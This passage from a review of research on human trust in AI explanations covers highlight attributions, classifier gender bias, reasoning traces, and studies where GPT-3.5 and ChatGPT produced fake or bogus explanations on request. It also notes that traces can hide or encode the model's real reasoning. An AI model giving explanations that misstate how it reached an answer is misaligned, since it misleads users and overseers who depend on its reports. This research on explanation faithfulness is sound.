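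One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights from a classifier that could use only task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The last group saw highlights from a classifier that could use only words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Both classifiers were real, and the researchers chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed. Both classifiers simply add up word weights, which helps make the highlights faithful.

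Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong. All six mistakes followed a stereotype, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

People who saw gendered highlights rated the system as less fair than people who saw task-relevant ones. They also overrode its recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the research. They tended to override recommendations that fitted a stereotype, for example by changing a woman's label from teacher to professor, whether or not the recommendation was right. Neither group's decisions were more accurate than those of people who saw no highlights.

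Users were right to suspect the classifier, because it did rely on gender. However, it also relied on gender for its correct labels, so users couldn't tell from the highlights which labels to override.

The extra overrides still made the outcome more equal. Schoeffer and colleagues measured the gap in errors between women and men. For professors, this is

gap = |share of women professors labelled teachers − share of men professors labelled teachers|.

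The system mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. If someone overrides a random fifth of the 12 recommendations that fit a stereotype, they will on average mislabel 60 per cent of the women professors and 20 per cent of the men, which shrinks the gap to 40 points. They will still make as many mistakes on average as the system did, because six of those 12 recommendations were right and six were wrong.

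With a more accurate system, random overrides would also reduce accuracy. A designer might accept lower accuracy for a smaller gap, but the smaller gap would not show that people have learned to spot errors.

Task-relevant highlights had the opposite effect on fairness. People who saw them followed stereotyped recommendations more often, including the wrong ones, and the gap in errors grew. The highlighted words looked like sensible evidence, and the classifier did use them, but it made the same six mistakes as the gendered classifier.

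Bias can also be hard to see when a classifier does rely on gendered words. The gendered vocabulary included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which are correlated with gender but don't obviously refer to it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* distinguishes in its subtitle between protected features, such as gender, and proxy features that stand in for them. A reader who saw only "art" highlighted in a teacher's biography would probably find it reasonable, so people who check for bias by looking for odd words will miss some of it.

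### How surprise affects trust and reliance

An experiment with images suggests that odd highlights can lower people's opinion of a system even when they can check its answers. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog" with either 95 or 70 per cent accuracy. Some students saw red boxes around telling features such as eyes and ears, some saw them around background or nondescript fur, and some saw none.

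Students who saw the meaningless boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than students who saw no boxes, although the labels were equally accurate for both groups. Students who saw the meaningful boxes didn't give higher estimates than those who saw none. This is some evidence that implausible highlights reduce trust more readily than plausible ones increase it. But the experiment had only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and display, so it could have missed a modest increase.

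The students' caution may have been rational. For one of the two measures, they predicted whether the system would label new pictures correctly, and a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on a dog indoors. No real model produced the boxes, so the experiment can't show whether their caution was warranted.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), studied surprise more directly. They asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position, with scores from an AI system to help. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. After each applicant, participants reported whether the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm.

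Inaccurate scores surprised people more and lowered their trust. In the statistical analysis, surprise accounted for all of inaccuracy's effect on stated trust, but less than half of its effect on behaviour, measured by how far people's own ratings departed from the system's scores. Because participants reported surprise and trust at the same time, the analysis can't establish that surprise caused the distrust.

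The task is only partly comparable to reading highlights, because participants were reacting to a surprising score. However, half of them also saw bar charts of how five facts about the applicant had affected the score, and some of the bars for inaccurate scores made little sense. In one case, English skills counted against an applicant who was fluent in English.

Such bars should have alerted people to the errors, but participants who saw charts were no more surprised by the wrong scores than those who did not, and their own ratings stayed closer to the scores. They also felt they understood the algorithm better. To notice the contradiction, they had to compare the chart with the CV, and many may not have done so. An odd word in a short review is easier to notice because the reader needs only general knowledge.

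### Distrust, invented reasons and learning

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded how people reasoned when deciding whether to follow an AI system. The 26 participants thought aloud while either guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or identifying a person's profession from a biography. Most had a lot of experience with machine learning. The researchers arranged for the system to be wrong in 6 of every 16 cases so that they could observe over-reliance.

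They identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the system:

- **Intuition about the answer.** One participant knew that some truck drivers are well paid and decided to ignore the system's prediction.
- **Intuition about the evidence.** Another noticed that the system had picked out "university" but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded that the person wasn't primarily a professor.
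- **Intuition about AI's limits.** People also overrode predictions when they thought that the case was one an AI system would handle badly.

Contradictions didn't always lead to distrust. When the system predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, one participant reasoned that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. That reasoning may have been correct, but the participant supplied the link between the words and the label, just as people did with "Chicago". Participants who had little idea of the answer often deferred to the system unless they found clear evidence against it. Those who were sure of the answer sometimes didn't look at the explanation.

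Each participant used two types of explanation. One showed the importance of each feature, using coloured words for biographies and bar charts for incomes. The other showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the system's prediction and the correct answer for each. People made no better decisions with the feature explanations than they did alone, and they over-relied on the system more. With the similar cases, they made better decisions than they or the system did alone.

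Chen and colleagues think this is partly because highlights interrupt people's own judgment. The colours lie on top of the text, and one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. People shown similar cases can form a view first and also see where the system has been wrong. The quantitative comparison was exploratory. It had few participants, all of whom talked through their decisions, so the effects may differ in size for ordinary users.

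These observations and the other experiments suggest that people are most likely to distrust an odd highlight when they know the task well and can't think of an innocent explanation for it. If the label already seems right, they can ignore the highlight with little consequence. They tend to invent a reason when the label is believable but the highlighted word isn't, and they are more likely to defer when their own view is weak. Learning seems to require information the highlight doesn't contain, such as a tested reason for the association or a case where the classifier was wrong.

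A casual reader of the Larkin review might dismiss the highlighted name as a glitch, while a film enthusiast might accept it as a good clue. Neither would learn when the name misleads the classifier. If the display also included an earlier review that panned a Larkin film but that the classifier labeled "positive", both could see that the name was outweighing the reviewer's opinion.

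## Trust in explanations written by large language models

A highlight can show which word mattered but not why, whereas a large language model can write out a reason. If asked why it labelled the Larkin review positive, a model might write, "The reviewer calls the acting superb, and Larkin's films usually get good reviews." A reader who would have dismissed a highlight on "Larkin" as a glitch can easily follow this explanation. But the model may have relied on both reasons, only one, or neither.

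The second reason comes from outside the review, which makes it hard to test. Deleting "Larkin" would show whether the name mattered, but not whether it mattered because of the director's reputation. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer, so if the answer changes after an edit, the change may have nothing to do with the explanation. They add that asking for an explanation can affect the answer it is supposed to explain.

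Written explanations are also fluent. Random highlights often look random, which is probably why they lowered trust in the tweet study. But a language model can write a sensible paragraph about a randomly chosen word, so readers don't see the oddness that might have warned them.

The findings about colour and word length don't carry over to written explanations, but some broader lessons do. Readers still can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, and the trust they report may differ from how much they rely on the model. Researchers also need to measure how often people accept right answers separately from how often they accept wrong ones.

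### Whether reasoning text explains the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This usually makes their answers more accurate, which is a reason to think the trace is more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace can help a model produce an answer without explaining how the model reached it.

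A model generates text in small pieces, and only the text so far carries over from one piece to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out much of your thinking.

They also describe a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the earlier numbers to work out each new one, but the list doesn't show the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 before using the number, so a reader would see 24 where the actual value is 14. These examples show that written steps can mislead a reader even when the program uses them, but not how often this happens with real models.

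Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace led to later ones. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on simple school maths problems. They removed one earlier sentence and had the model write the next sentence again. If the rewritten sentence had a different meaning, they counted the removed sentence as a cause.

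Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a model's reasoning trace up to a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the marked one. They even saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy differed widely between the models, at 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's.

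In one problem about a runner's weekly distance, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious choice of an earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints.

This example also shows a weakness of the test. The problem gave the length of the sprints, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Redundancy distorts comprehensiveness scores for highlights in the same way. When the researchers deleted "let me break this down", the model wrote a different next sentence, but it may still have used the sprint length one sentence later. The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting what prompts a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer, and it didn't measure trust.

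### Explanations that a model made up on request

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried to vary faithfulness directly. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing a headline with help from several assistants. GPT-3.5 had written the headlines from short extracts of articles. For some headlines, the researchers asked the model to explain how it had chosen the headline. For others, they asked for a "completely fake explanation" that differed from its actual logic. In one version, they also gave the model unrelated articles and told it to refer to them in the fake explanation.

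Participants first rated each response by itself. Their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and didn't differ significantly between types of response (*p* = 0.60). When they then ranked groups of responses side by side, they placed the fake explanations below the ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may recognise misleading explanations when they can compare them with others, but are poor at catching them in isolation, which is how people usually see a chatbot's answers.

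Headlines with no explanation were rated about as high as those with fake explanations, so the ratings don't show that fake explanations inflate trust. In the rankings, fake explanations did place above a headline without one, but that headline came with a statement that the assistant had thought deeply about it. Some participants gave this kind of statement as a reason for distrust, so a plain headline would have been a fairer comparison.

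It is also unclear whether people ranked the fake explanations lower because they were unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either. A model that can't report its own logic can't reliably leave it out of a fake explanation, so some of the fake explanations may have been accurate. The ones that referred to unrelated articles may simply have looked irrelevant, and participants also gave irrelevance as a reason for distrust.

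The headlines differed too, because the researchers generated a new one with each prompt. The rankings roughly followed how closely the headlines matched journalists' headlines, though most of those differences weren't significant. People may have been ranking the headlines as much as the explanations.

### Explanations built on a random line of a song

The tweet study lacked a comparison with explanations that are plausible but have no connection to the system's decision. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call these "bogus explanations". Their 80 participants judged whether ten past entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last, using the lyrics and a short clip of each song. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also saw an explanation for each prediction.

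The researchers set the predictions themselves, without an AI system, to be right half of the time and to contradict roughly half of each person's choices. To produce an explanation, they picked a random line from the song, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain the prediction. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a line from an Austrian song suggested determination and would appeal to many people. It also praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the supposed system had only the lyrics and the names of the artist and country.

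When the system disagreed with people, they switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with explanations.

By contrast, median stated trust was higher with explanations (−0.22) than without (−0.55), on a scale from −2 to 2. But only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how people saw the system or how willing they were to switch. On a separate question, the group with explanations was more doubtful that the system could pick the next Eurovision winner.

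Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the system couldn't have known. So people can find an explanation plausible without following the advice that comes with it. The participants may have been reluctant to switch answers because they had already committed to one, a possibility the same research group examined in its 2026 study.

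Spillner and colleagues' experiment had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people trust bogus explanations more than faithful ones. The researchers planned a further study to compare the two.

### Errors and confidence in the explanation

People react to an explanation when they can see an error in it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, with step-by-step explanations that were either correct or contained a planted error. When the question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the answer was "no" in both versions, but the flawed explanation placed Miami in California.

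The researchers also varied whether the explanation ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. The table shows average trust in the answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often people accepted it.

| Explanation | Trust in the answer | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.09 | 94% |
| With an error | 3.81 | 86% |
| Ends with confidence | 4.14 | 96% |
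| Ends with nothing added | 3.97 | 91% |
| Ends with doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

The wording of one sentence changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, while a factual or logical error changed it by 8. The researchers assigned the sentence without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so it gave people no good reason to accept or reject anything.

A planted error doesn't make an explanation unfaithful, since a model might really have placed Miami in California, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure what the model had relied on. Their study also can't show whether explanations raise trust, because every participant had access to one.

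It does show how people respond when an explanation conflicts with what they know. One participant became "more wary" when the final answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to a different one. Rejecting the answer about Miami would be under-reliance, since it is correct. But like a highlight on "Larkin", the error in the reasoning is a fair reason to be careful with the model's other answers. Most people know roughly where Miami is, but they might not notice a similar error on an unfamiliar topic.

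### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines how people judge answers they can't easily check. The study used problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but had little chance of solving most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment.

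There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others saw it with one of these:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- an explanation arguing that the answer was right
- arguments both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *b* is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then with equal numbers of each

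false trust = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2.

The second equation gives *b* = 1 + *a* − 2 × accuracy, which is how the table's column for wrong answers follows from their figures for *a* and accuracy. (Their own figures for wrong answers differ from these by about one point.)

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
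| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues say that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They suggest in a footnote that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. That is reasonable, but it implies that the explanations helped.

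The measure can also hide harm. People who saw a supporting explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, yet their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right ones. The column for wrong answers is more useful to a user who mainly wants to avoid them.

They also conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Both did make people more willing to accept answers, but acceptance rose by 14 or 15 points for right answers and by only 2 to 5 points for wrong ones, so people got somewhat better at telling the two apart.

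They also conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the trace were just as accurate. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, equal accuracy means an equal gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which was 21 points in both groups. The best support for using arguments on both sides is that they led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

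Even that result is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 per cent is about six answers. If every judgment were independent, two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. Only the increases in accepted right answers are that large, and they barely reach it. Judgments by the same person aren't independent, so the difference would have to be even larger, and the results section includes no significance tests.

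The study didn't vary faithfulness, but one result is relevant to it. People rated the supporting explanation helpful for understanding how the AI system reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace. Yet the supporting explanations had played no part in producing the answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards to justify DeepSeek-R1's answers.

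When people found a trace helpful, they had judged 87 per cent of the answers correct, although half of them were wrong. When they didn't find it helpful, they had judged 36 per cent correct. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have found it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion, rather than being persuaded by it.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), 559 people solved ten problems like those on a law school entrance test with a language model's help. People who saw summaries of the model's reasoning trusted it more and found it more pleasant to use than people who saw only its answers, but they did not solve the problems any better. The summaries were linked to people's overestimates of their own performance through how pleasant they found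 the model, not how much they trusted it.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation formats help them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. People preferred the more structured formats, such as plans and breakdowns into sub-problems, but were better at finding errors in simpler step-by-step text.

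### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that self-explanations are often highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that they can still be useful. They propose also judging them by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on those decisions. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

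An explanation used this way is an argument about the patient that the doctor can check against the medical record. It doesn't matter much whether the model relied on the same evidence, because a good argument is still good if the model came up with it after choosing its answer. Palod and colleagues' arguments on both sides worked like this, and people could make some use of them even though another model had written them.

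Developers who want to fix a model and people who contest its decisions still need faithful explanations, and Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a supplement to faithfulness. Their position is most convincing if one first asks whether the user needs to learn about the case or about the model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using a language model to put the results of a more faithful explanation method into plain words. For the Larkin review, an attribution method could identify the name as the main influence, and the language model could explain what that means for other reviews. The language model might add a cause that isn't in the original result or leave one out, so they want the system to check the text against that result before anyone sees it.

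They propose testing whether explanations are actionable by comparing people's decisions with and without them, measuring accuracy, time and harmful overrides of good advice. These experiments would show whether an explanation helps but not whether it is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's random punctuation would also pass.
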